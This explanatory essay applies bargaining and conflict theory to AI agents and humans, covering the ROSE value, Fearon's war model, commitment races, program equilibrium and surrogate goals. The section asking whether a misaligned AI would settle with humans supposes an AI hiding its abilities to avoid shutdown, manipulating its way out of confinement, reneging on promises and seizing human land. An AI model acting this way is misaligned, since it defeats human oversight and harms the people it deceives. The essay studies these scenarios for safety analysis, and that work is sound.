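Appel also proved that no party gets more than the largest payoff it could have had without any payments. This limits what extortionists can collect, but it equally limits agents, such as the baker, that can help others enormously and have little to gain themselves.

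### Several ROSE points

When the parties have linear utilities and can pay each other, every game has a single ROSE value. Without a common currency, each point on the Pareto frontier implies its own exchange rate between the parties' utilities. A point is a ROSE point if it matches the division that the rule gives at that rate, and a game can have several such points.

For two parties who must agree on an outcome, every ROSE point is at least as good for both as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose. The loser can still walk away, so the winner can't choose an outcome that gives the loser less than its disagreement payoff. If A and B divide 60 units and get nothing without a deal, the winner takes all 60, so each expects 30. For linear agents, an expected 30 each is already on the frontier and is also the ROSE value. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008)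 had already used a similar coin toss as the disagreement point itself.

This gives the disagreement point a much smaller role than it has in Nash's solution. Suppose failure to agree would also hurt B as much as losing 12 units. Nash's solution would lower B's share from 30 to 24, but the ROSE value would leave it at 30, since A still couldn't take more than all 60. If B could instead get 12 units elsewhere, A could take at most 48, and both rules would give B 36. Under the ROSE value, B therefore gains from a good alternative because it limits what A can demand, but doesn't lose from having a terrible one.

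For games with several ROSE points, Appel suggested that the parties bargain over which one to use, and then bargain again if that negotiation also has several ROSE points. Each round should guarantee both parties more than the last, until only tiny amounts remain in dispute. A reader objected that one stubborn player could still threaten everything to win the last tiny amount. Appel replied that the other player can at least make sure that the stubborn player doesn't benefit from being stubborn. No one has proved that the process converges or that a version for more than two parties works.

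### Threats with conditions attached

Threat resistance covers weapons that do the same damage whatever the victim does. A weapon that goes off only if the victim refuses a demand is more dangerous. Suppose A can set its device to destroy B's 30 units unless B first hands them all over. When A has the initiative, B loses its 30 units whether or not it complies, so A can get B to comply by offering it a tiny amount, and A ends up with almost all 60 units. When B has the initiative, each keeps 30. On average A gets about 45 and B about 15, as under the CoCo value.

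If A demands x units, its ROSE value rises by x/2. If both parties have such devices, whoever has the initiative takes everything, so each expects 30.

The rule still limits the effect of threats, because the threatener's gain is proportional to what the threat can extract, regardless of how much harm it would do. When A threatened something that C would give up 90 units to prevent, C handed over all 30 of its units under Nash's solution, whereas A gains at most 15 under the ROSE value.

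This weakness is especially serious for AI agents, because a program that can bind A to a threat, as Nash's threat model requires, can usually also check whether B has paid. The agents most able to make the threats that the ROSE value ignores can therefore also make the ones it still rewards. The rule does remove the incentive to build weapons that can't distinguish a victim that pays from one that refuses.

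Appel could adapt the uniqueness proof to two active parties only by using conditions that seemed too contrived to be convincing. Nobody has derived the rule from simpler assumptions about how agents behave. Appel also left open how to extend it to private information, as Kalai and Kalai had done for the CoCo value.

There has been little later work. Treutlein recommended the ROSE value for further study because cooperation between distant agents also needs a disagreement point free of threats. In *looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, another forum user suggested giving parties several turns in the order of initiative, or having a fraction of every payment disappear in transit, but gave no results for either idea.

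Appel kept looking for a rule that also resists conditional threats. Commenting as Diffractor, Appel announced a candidate, then reported that conditional threats still worked against it. A different candidate provably withstood them, but Appel gave no details and said a lot of work remained.

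## When destroying the others pays: conquest, bargaining range and parties without leverage

The ROSE value gives A nothing for a weapon that can only destroy B's 30 units, because A has no reason of its own to use it. If A could defeat B and take the units, it would attack for its own benefit, whether or not B was willing to negotiate. Seizure gives A an outside option, which is something it can get without B's agreement. A isn't making a threat when it says it will attack unless it gets a better offer, just as a bank isn't making one when it says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying.

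Rules that ignore threats therefore don't protect B from seizure, and neither does refusing at random.

### The range of deals that prevent a war

Both sides always lose something by fighting a war, so they would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational states nevertheless fail to do this. In Fearon's model, A and B dispute a resource of size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also makes A lose c_A and B lose c_B, measured as shares of the resource.

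If both have linear utility, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A rejects any smaller peaceful share than p − c_A. B rejects any deal that leaves it with less than 1 − p − c_B, so A can't get more than p + c_B. A's peaceful share x must therefore satisfy

p − c_A ≤ x ≤ p + c_B.

The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of fighting. This is also the surplus from agreement, so there is always some deal that both sides prefer to war.

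Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.8, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.05 and B's by 0.15. War is then worth 0.75 to A and 0.05 to B, so A's share can be anything from 0.75 to 0.95. The rules from earlier sections give different points in that range.

| Rule | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division of the surplus | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| A makes a final offer | 0.95 | 0.05 |
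| B makes a final offer | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| CoCo value | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| ROSE value, if only A can start a war | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The ROSE value lets B keep everything the two save by not fighting, but it gives A what A could expect to win by attacking. If each started with half of the resource, B would have to hand over half of its holdings, even though this is the rule that treats B best. If A already held 0.8 of the resource, it would expect to end up with less by attacking, so any demand for more would be a threat, which the ROSE value would ignore.

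The most B can keep is 1 − p + c_A, its chance of winning plus A's losses from fighting. If A is certain to win, B can keep at most c_A. If A also loses nothing by fighting, the range shrinks to a single point where A gets everything. B's losses don't raise the most it can keep, because they only make B willing to accept less.

Like the taxpayers in Aumann and Kurz's model, B can improve its position by being ready to destroy its own holdings. Suppose A and B hold 30 units each, and B arranges for its units to be destroyed if it loses. A would then have only its own 30 units if it won, so with the same odds and costs it would expect 0.8 × 30 − 3 = 21 units from a war, less than the 30 it keeps in peace. This works only if A believes it can't disable the arrangement first.

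### Why rational agents might still fight

A deal can fail if the parties disagree about their chances of winning. In the example, A insists on at least 0.75. If B thinks its own chance of winning is 0.5 instead of 0.2, it insists on at least 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, and the two demands add up to more than the whole resource. In general, no deal satisfies both sides if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + c_A + c_B.

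Fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon attributes such disagreements to private information. That leaves the question of why the two sides don't share what they know, since doing so could avoid a war. Fearon argues that each side also wants a better deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

In 1904, most Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated even odds if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining the plan would have made it less likely to work.

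War can also occur when the sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A can make a final offer but doesn't know whether a war would cost B 0.15 or 0.05. B accepts a demand for 0.85 in both cases. It accepts a demand for 0.95 only if its cost is 0.15, and otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.75 to A. If the chance of the higher cost is q, the larger demand is worth 0.95q + 0.75(1 − q) to A, which is more than 0.85 when q is above one half. A linear agent that puts q at 60% therefore demands 0.95 and accepts a 40% chance of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high.

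AI systems might have less destructive ways to settle such disagreements. They could simulate the war, or fight over 1% of the resource and agree to treat the result as binding. But an agent whose advantage depends on surprise would lose some of that advantage by taking part in an accurate simulation.

Even agents with no secrets may fight if they can't commit to a deal. This can happen when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.9 if it attacked first and 0.65 if B did. A will refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and B only if A's share is at most 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80. Both would prefer many peaceful divisions to a war, but under each of them at least one side would gain by attacking first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves, and thinks they more often make other disputes harder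 to settle.

A shift in power can also cause war. Suppose the resource yields one batch of goods every year, and both agents value each year's batch at 90% of the previous year's, so all the batches together are worth 10 of this year's. A would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.8 from next year on. B would lose one batch by fighting.

If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 batches. If it waits, A will be able to demand 90% of every later batch, since that leaves B no worse off than fighting then. Even if A gives B the whole of this year's batch, B can expect only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 batches in total. B therefore attacks. A would gladly promise B 70% of every batch, which would be worth 7 batches to B, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep that promise.

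This can happen even if B doesn't fear an attack because, as Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem, including those caused by first-strike advantages and by disputes over territory that affects future strength.

Fearon also considered indivisible stakes, such as a throne. These could in principle rule out every acceptable compromise, although the parties could still take turns, pay each other or draw lots. Powell disputes that such stakes leave no room for a deal. Agents with linear utilities would lose nothing by drawing lots.

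### What linear utility takes away

Fearon's model allows for states that dislike risk, and for them the range of acceptable deals is wider. Suppose fighting costs nothing and A would win with probability 0.8, but each side's utility is the square root of its share. A's expected utility from war is 0.8, the same as it would get from a guaranteed share of 0.64. B's is 0.2, the same as it would get from a guaranteed share of 0.04. Any deal that gives A between 0.64 and 0.96 is therefore better for both sides than war.

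With linear utility, this range shrinks to the single point 0.8. Better weapons that made wars quick and clean would therefore remove the reason to settle for linear agents, but not for states that fear defeat.

### A coalition that doesn't need the weak

With three or more agents, the danger to a weak agent depends on whether the strong ones need its help. Let A, B and C hold 30 units each. A and B can defeat C together, losing 4 units, but neither can do it alone, and C is too weak to help anyone attack. If A and B attack, they end up with 86 of the 90 units, so if they bargain as a block, C can keep at most 4.

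C's best chance is to separate A and B. If they attacked and split the gains equally, each would get 13 units, so C could offer A 14 units to stay out. B would then get nothing, and could respond by offering A a larger share of the gains from attacking, or by offering C to stay neutral itself for less than 14 units.

No division ends this competition. A and C can keep their 60 units if A won't attack, so they would reject any division that gave B more than 30. B and C would likewise reject any that gave A more than 30. That leaves at least 30 for C, but then A and B would do better by attacking C. The Shapley value gives C about 11.3 units and the others about 39.3 each.

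C's leverage disappears if A and B can bind themselves to each other before C makes an offer. It also disappears if A can defeat C alone and B has no reason to interfere. C then keeps at most what A would lose by attacking, however many other agents there are. The strong agents can share C's units among themselves, and a division they all consider fair may leave C with almost nothing.

### Would a misaligned AI settle with humans?

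These questions matter in AI safety because humans might one day be the weak party. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI models, thinks an AI with different goals would be more likely to negotiate with humans than fight them. In the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Barnett (2024) recommended a law paper of the same name and said it matched many of Barnett's own thoughts about AI governance.

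Barnett argues that if fighting wastes resources, both sides would prefer some deal to war. The usual obstacles to such a deal are uncertainty about the other side's strength, inability to commit and indivisible stakes, but Barnett sees little reason to expect them to prevent one. When asked, Barnett estimated about a 5% chance that a misaligned AI would directly cause human extinction, assuming that transformative AI arrives this century.

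Indivisible stakes are unlikely to be the problem, but the other two obstacles are harder to dismiss. An AI that is gaining power resembles A in the power-shift example. Humans might want to shut it down while they still can, and it might hide its abilities for that reason. If it promised humans a share, it would later be strong enough to take that share back.

Humans might dislike the terms of a deal even if both sides can make it binding. Suppose an AI would win a fight with probability 99% but would lose 0.1% of the resources at stake by fighting. Humans could then get at most 1 − 0.99 + 0.001, or 1.1%, and they would get less if the AI could make the final offer.

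Barnett has suggested that humans could still be well off with a very small share. That is plausible for a share of the reachable universe, but less plausible if the AI first needs the Earth to expand. At Bangladesh's population density, eight billion people would occupy about 4% of the world's land, and agriculture now uses about a third of the world's land. Leaving that land to humans might slow down an AI in a hurry to expand, and any delay would reduce how much of the universe it could later reach.

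### Payment for having made it

Humans might also claim a share because the AI would not exist without them. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, rejects this argument. He argues that an AI that wants paperclips would give humans resources only in exchange for paperclips it would otherwise lack. Once humans have built and released the AI, giving them a share doesn't make it any more likely that they did so, and only reduces the number of paperclips.

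Under logical decision theory, an AI could have a reason to share with humans who can predict what it will do. Suppose humans have the AI confined and will release it only if it would later give them half of the universe. An AI that would share gets half, while one that wouldn't gets nothing. Soares accepts this logic but thinks the humans' decision wouldn't really depend on what the AI would do. Suppose they look at its code, decide that there is a 50% chance that it would share, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe sounds better than the alternatives. They would release a treacherous AI on the same grounds, and it would keep the whole universe, twice as much as an AI that shares.

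We can calculate how good the humans' judgement has to be. Let h be the chance that they release an AI that would pay them a share s, and let t be the chance that they release an otherwise identical AI that wouldn't. A linear AI does better by being willing to pay only if

h × (1 − s) > t.

To get half of the resources, humans must be more than twice as likely to release an AI that would give them that share as one that wouldn't, but to get 1%, they need to be only about 1% more likely. This suggests that humans should ask for little, and Soares agrees that a single star system would be much easier to get than half of everything. But a star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable resources, and Soares expects that a superintelligence could establish, with an even smaller chance of error, that the humans were looking at the wrong thing. It would need about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses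 provide.

Soares adds that the AI might manipulate its way out instead of bargaining, that another AI might offer to accept less, and that humans would have to specify what they wanted precisely enough for the AI to deliver it. People who understood an AI well enough to overcome these obstacles could probably build one that shared their goals, so they wouldn't need the bargain. This last claim is a guess, because checking whether an AI will keep one promise might turn out to be easier than giving it good goals.

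A different argument for the makers uses the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all orders of arrival. If neither the makers nor the AI could achieve anything without the other, whichever arrives second adds the whole total, so each gets half. On this view, the AI owes its makers half of whatever it produces.

That result depends on treating the AI's creation as something its makers can still withhold. Once the AI exists and can act alone, it can produce the whole total by itself, and its makers add nothing. They are in the same position as Appel's baker, who baked the bread before agreeing on a price. The Shapley value doesn't determine which description to use.

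The makers' half also depends on which other parties are included. If any one of k developers could have made this AI, the AI adds the whole total unless it comes first in the joining order, so it gets k/(k + 1) of the total. With ten possible developers, the AI gets about 91% and each developer gets less than 1%. If the AI instead needed nine separate contributors, such as a chip maker and a data supplier, all ten parties would get a tenth. Someone who regards the Shapley value as a standard of fairness can use these numbers to work out how much an AI ought to give the others, but the numbers don't give an AI that only wants paperclips a reason to share.

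Giving its makers a share would be in the AI's interest if they had been able to tell beforehand whether it would do so, and would have refused to make it if it wouldn't. The argument from the makers' contribution then depends on the same ability to read the AI's intentions as Soares's bargain with a confined AI.

### Trade as something an attacker would lose

Humans would have more leverage if the AI needed them alive. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), the law paper that Barnett recommended, proposes creating this need by letting AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations, which also pursue their own goals, already have these rights.

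Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players that can each attack or ignore the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack. In their view, present law makes this worse because an AI's owner may delete it at will and the state will help. The owner gains from shutting down a flawed AI, while everyone else shares the risk that it will fight back.

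A right not to be deleted or mistreated wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose humans exploit an obedient AI but give it some protection, which transfers part of their 5,000 payoff to the AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to fighting, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. A transfer of 1,500 satisfies both, but if the payoff were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right, because honouring it reduces their payoff.

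Courts can enforce contracts for ordinary trades, such as a vaccine in return for computing power, and these leave both sides better off. A contract not to attack would be useless, since no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. But if each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. In Fearon's terms, the prospect of trade raises the AI's cost of war, because an attack would also destroy its future gains.

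Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

One weakness of their model is that it ignores discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if each side values each trade a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. That limit is equivalent to a discount rate of about 20% a year with one trade a day, or less than 1% a year with one trade a month.

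Even with trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Trade adds a peaceful equilibrium that is better for both, but each side has to trust the other to choose it. Every purchase of computing power may also make the AI stronger, which could bring back the problem of shifting power.

The most serious difficulty is that the argument fails if humans have nothing left to sell, as Salib and Goldstein accept. They also restrict it to AIs of moderate power, for which war is risky. They think humans may have something to sell for a long time because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI is better than people at everything, it may gain by leaving some tasks to them and spending its own time on more valuable ones.

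However, comparative advantage shows only that both sides can gain from trade if humans keep their resources. Suppose a person's work is worth 2 units a year to an AI, while the land and energy that support the person would produce 5 units a year for the AI if it took them. The AI could profit by hiring the person, but it would profit more by taking the land and energy. Trade prevents seizure only if it is worth more to the AI than the resources it could seize minus the cost of fighting for them.

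### Agreeing on shares before anyone knows who will win

A party might have leverage now even if it will have none later. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that rivals could make before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would improve extremely quickly. Its main example is an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources, made while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate.

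In the example, the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase adds the same utility. Fighting at even odds is therefore worth the same to each side as a certain 100 units. If they divided the 10,000 units instead, each would settle for slightly more than 100, which leaves a surplus of about 9,800.

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Surplus from a deal, with logarithmic utility |
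|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% of the total |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

An even split remains acceptable to both as long as neither side's chance is above about 92%. Forethought also proves that the expected surplus falls as the parties learn more, so a pair should expect to lose by waiting even if its odds start out uneven. The weaker side could offer the stronger one part of today's surplus to sign early.

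These gains come entirely from risk aversion. To a linear side at even odds, the same gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half of the 10,000 on offer. Two linear sides would therefore have no reason to sign unless the contest would waste resources. If it would waste 1,000 units, a deal would save about that much whether one side's chance of winning was 50% or 90%, so learning more about who would win wouldn't reduce the surplus. They would hurry to stop using up resources on the contest, or to reach a deal before a shift in power made one impossible to enforce.

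The result changes again if only one side has linear utility. Suppose humans have logarithmic utility, a linear AI has the same even chance of winning, and the stakes are unchanged. Humans would accept anything above 100 units, while the AI would insist on at least 5,000.5. Nash's solution gives humans about 1,380 units, or 14% of the total, although fighting would give them an even chance of getting nearly everything. Humans accept much less than their expected share to avoid the risk, and the AI, which is indifferent to risk, gets the difference.

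An early deal also has to hold once the winner is known. Forethought acknowledges that a side confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and that reputation and sanctions would not stop it. The two sides could try to grow at the same rate, so that neither gained a decisive lead, or build AI systems to enforce the terms, but nobody has tested such arrangements at this scale.

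People might also sign away resources before they understand what those resources are worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people soon sold them for very little to a small group that understood their value better. Forethought suggests capping the share of their future resources that people can commit, perhaps at 10%, and letting an impartial judge cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. But each safeguard also gives the eventual winner another way to challenge the deal.

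## When demands clash: commitments and ways to limit the damage

Fearon traced wars between rational states mainly to private information and to promises that nobody could enforce. Agents with no secrets and perfect enforcement can still fight, because they can bind themselves to demands that add up to more than the whole resource.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. Each can hand the negotiation to a successor program that will never accept less than 60, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both appoint such a program before checking, their demands add up to 120. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2026) uses a similar case to explain how binding commitments could worsen conflict between AI systems. The agenda describes planned work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how to prevent such conflict.

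This can happen without either agent making a mistake. Suppose incompatible demands lead to a war that destroys half of the resource, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 25 units. An agent that waits instead of locking in a demand gets the 40 units that a locked-in opponent leaves, and two agents that wait split the resource equally. Each cell of the table gives A's units and then B's.

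| | B locks in 60 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 60 | 25, 25 | 60, 40 |
| A waits | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If A thinks that B has locked in with probability q, it expects 60(1 − q) + 25q from locking in and 50(1 − q) + 40q from waiting. Locking in is better if q is below 40%. If each agent puts the probability that the other has locked in at 30%, both lock in and fight, although each made the best choice given its beliefs.

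Each agent could demand 60 but drop that demand if it discovers that the other has locked in a demand too. But DiGiovanni points out that an opponent that knows about this escape clause can make a high demand and wait for the agent to back down. Each agent may therefore decide to leave the clause out.

### The race to commit first

A commitment helps an agent only if its opponent learns about it and adjusts. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of its opponent's commitment. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) warns that agents that choose purely by consequences can get caught in a race to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. An agent might commit before it has thought carefully about its opponent, because working out what the opponent will do can have the same effect as being told. If A works out that B will demand 60, A's best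 reply is to take 40, just as if B had told it.

Some decision theorists hope that updateless agents could avoid the race. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, so it can't lose bargaining power by learning what its opponent has done. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as when an agent hasn't thought of an obvious compromise. But if A and B both ignore each other's demands, the table above still applies, and each will commit to demanding 60 if it initially thought the other probably wouldn't.

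The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on each agent not simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the proposed solution can keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

A reader of DiGiovanni's later work described a scheme with this aim. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond what the agent was willing to leave, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand d, each ends up with 200 − 3d. Two demands of 51 therefore leave 47 units each. Two demands of 60 leave 20 each, less than the 25 each would expect from the war, and two demands of 67 leave nothing.

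### What reading each other's code can do

Software agents might avoid some of these clashes by reading each other's source code. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. Without access to each other's code, both take the dollar. If the players submit programs that can read each other's code, one player can submit a program that gives $3 if the other program is identical to it and otherwise takes $1. The other player then gets $3 by submitting the same program and at most $1 by submitting anything else. Both players can therefore submit this program and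 get $3 each. But if one copy contained an extra space, the programs would no longer be identical and both would take $1.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) solved this problem with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

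This works because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a reason to trust each other. Players dividing a resource, however, disagree about which outcome to aim for. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. One time slot is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0.

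Suppose each user expects the other's program to ask for the other user's favourite slot but give way to any program that never changes its request. Each user then does best by submitting a program that never changes its request. If both do so, the meeting doesn't happen. The programs' ability to read each other perfectly doesn't prevent this, because the users had to choose their programs before anyone could read them.

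Readable code can also make conflict more likely. Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that an aggressive commitment is more attractive if the other side can verify it.

### Must the other side adjust to a firm refusal?

Yudkowsky's policy of refusing unfair demands at random deters opponents that choose their demands according to the policy they face. DiGiovanni's 2023 post argues that we can't count on opponents to choose this way. The refuser doesn't adapt its policy to the demander's, because that would invite exploitation. The demander can reason the same way and make a demand that it won't change, whatever the refuser does.

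In an earlier example, A demanded 12 units from B and could destroy B's 30 units by giving up 1 of its own. If A knows that B will never give in, A has no reason to make the threat, so B should never give in. But if B knows that A will never back down, B does better by paying, so A should, by the same argument, never back down. If both agents adopt these policies, B loses all 30 units and A loses 1.

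Whether B does better by being firm or by giving in depends on r, the probability that A will carry out its threat regardless of B's policy. If B is firm, it expects 30(1 − r) units. If B is known to give in, A will threaten it in any case, so B keeps 18. Being firm is better only if r is below 40%.

Losses from threatening firm targets should eventually make A stop, but only if almost all targets are firm and A learns this before committing itself. In this example, A loses 1 unit on each target that refuses and gains 12 from each that gives in, so threatening everyone is profitable if more than 1 target in 13 gives in. The losses are a stronger deterrent when A loses more by carrying out a threat. If A lost 30 units instead of 1 when it destroyed B's units, it would need more than 71% of its targets to give in.

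Targets can also cooperate. If A threatens 100 agents like B, it loses money as long as at least 93 refuse, so the targets could all pledge to refuse. The pledges have to be binding, because an agent facing a threat that A will certainly carry out would rather keep 18 units than none. A also has to see the pledges before it commits. Alternatively, the targets might reason so similarly that each can expect the others to make whatever choice it makes. But threateners can cooperate too, for example by building a shared reputation for never backing down.

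DiGiovanni doubts that all capable agents will reason alike about bargaining. Even agents that accept the same decision theory may start with different beliefs about their opponents, and they may face high-stakes negotiations before they are very good at negotiating. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

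### A model that doesn't assume equilibrium

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how two AIs, Alice and Bob, might reach this point. It divides their interaction at a time T, when both first know exactly which bargaining program the other has committed to.

After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demands and what it will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob split the resource accordingly. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would.

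Before T, each agent can do three kinds of things. It can commit to a program or to limits on its later choice of program, such as never accepting less than half. It can open or close channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking more or developing better ways to make and verify commitments. Alice's program could be fairly complicated. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

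In this model, an agent might have reason to avoid information. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Meanwhile, Bob might lock in a high demand, expecting her to adjust. Alice can try to discourage him by blocking herself from learning his demand until her program is ready. This is risky, since Bob may be doing the same.

DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that the agents have no private information, and that only two interact at a time. The model allows them to commit at different times and in several steps, and doesn't require them to share a decision theory or play a Nash equilibrium. In the 60–60 example, both agents locking in isn't an equilibrium, because each would have done better by waiting. A theory limited to equilibria in which neither agent randomizes would therefore leave out this outcome, the one the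 agents most need to avoid. But the model is qualitative, so it doesn't predict how often agents will clash.

### Simulating the war

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they began with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The parties can make the same demands as before and agree only to make a failed negotiation less damaging, so they don't have to agree on a fair split.

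One method is to replace a war with its predicted outcome. In the 60–60 example, A and B could toss a coin for all 100 units, so that each expects 50 instead of the 25 it would expect from war. If A had an 80% chance of winning, it would expect 80 units instead of 40, and B would expect 20 instead of 10. Since both have linear utility, they could also skip the lottery and divide the units 80 to 20. They have to agree on the odds, so private information can still prevent a deal.

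A less destructive clash also gives both agents a reason to demand more. With a real war, A should lock in 60 only if the probability q that B has done so is below 40%. With a simulated war, locking in gives A 60(1 − q) + 50q and waiting gives it 50(1 − q) + 40q, so locking in is better by 10 units whatever q is. If A locks in because it expects a simulation and B turns out not to accept simulations, the two fight a real war that A would otherwise have avoided.

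Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, keep the strategic structure of the original game. The players choose symbolic moves, called tokens, and commit to actions and payments that depend on which tokens they choose. Each player's new payoff must equal its old payoff multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The players should then choose tokens just as they would have chosen the original moves. If no payoff is lower than before, no player ends up worse off than in the original game.

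Their example is a version of Chicken. Each player gets −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and itself 0. It would never choose this unpaid, but the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, so the first player can pay the second to concede. With such payments, the players can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. The outcome that gave them 5 and 1 now gives them 5 and 3, and if neither token swerves, each player gets −2 instead of −9. They produce the −2 by randomising between crashing and both swerving, with a 5/12 chance of crashing.

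This method can't help A and B in the 60–60 example. The deals that give them 60 and 40 already use the whole resource, so neither agent's payoff can rise without lowering the other's. The method must therefore leave payoffs of 60 and 40 unchanged, and only a rule that leaves every payoff unchanged can do that.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this obstacle by bringing in an outsider. Suppose that if A and B clash, they toss a coin for all 100 units and the winner gives half to the outsider. Each still expects 25 units from a clash. In return, the outsider pays them in advance. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of a clash, it expects to receive 10 units, so it could pay each agent up to 5. Both agents are then 5 units better off whether or not they clash, and neither has a new reason to lock in. The outsider would pay less if it suspected them of secretly planning to avoid a clash. Sauerberg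 and Oesterheld show that such arrangements exist in almost any game where the total isn't fixed.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the person cares about. Suppose B's owner makes B care as much about A burning 1 unit of A's own money as about losing B's 30 units. A can then demand 12 units and threaten to burn the money. This costs A the same as destroying B's units and is equally likely to make B pay. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B's owner still has all 30 units.

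A surrogate goal can reduce the expected loss to B's owner without anyone having to decide whether A's demand was fair. Under the policy of refusing at random, B's owner expects to keep about 29 units if A threatens the surrogate goal, compared with about 1.4 if A makes the original threat. A's expected payoff is the same in both cases, so B's owner can give A a reason to switch by choosing a surrogate threat that reduces A's payoff slightly less when carried out.

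A has to believe that B will respond to the surrogate threat in the same way as it would to the original threat. B's owner would be tempted to have B refuse every surrogate threat, since nothing bad would follow, but then A would return to the original threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways of giving language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. Explaining the goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a procedure with three separate prompts both worked much better. The first prompt has the model check whether it is facing a surrogate threat, and the second has it translate any such threat into the ordinary one. The third has it respond to the translation without mentioning surrogate goals, because revealing that the original threat was harmless might make the model less likely to give in.

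The three-prompt procedure had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the probability of the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models. Every response was either to give in or to refuse. It is harder to say what a surrogate goal requires if the target can also fight back, for example by running adverts to counter a smear campaign.

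### What transparent agents can secure

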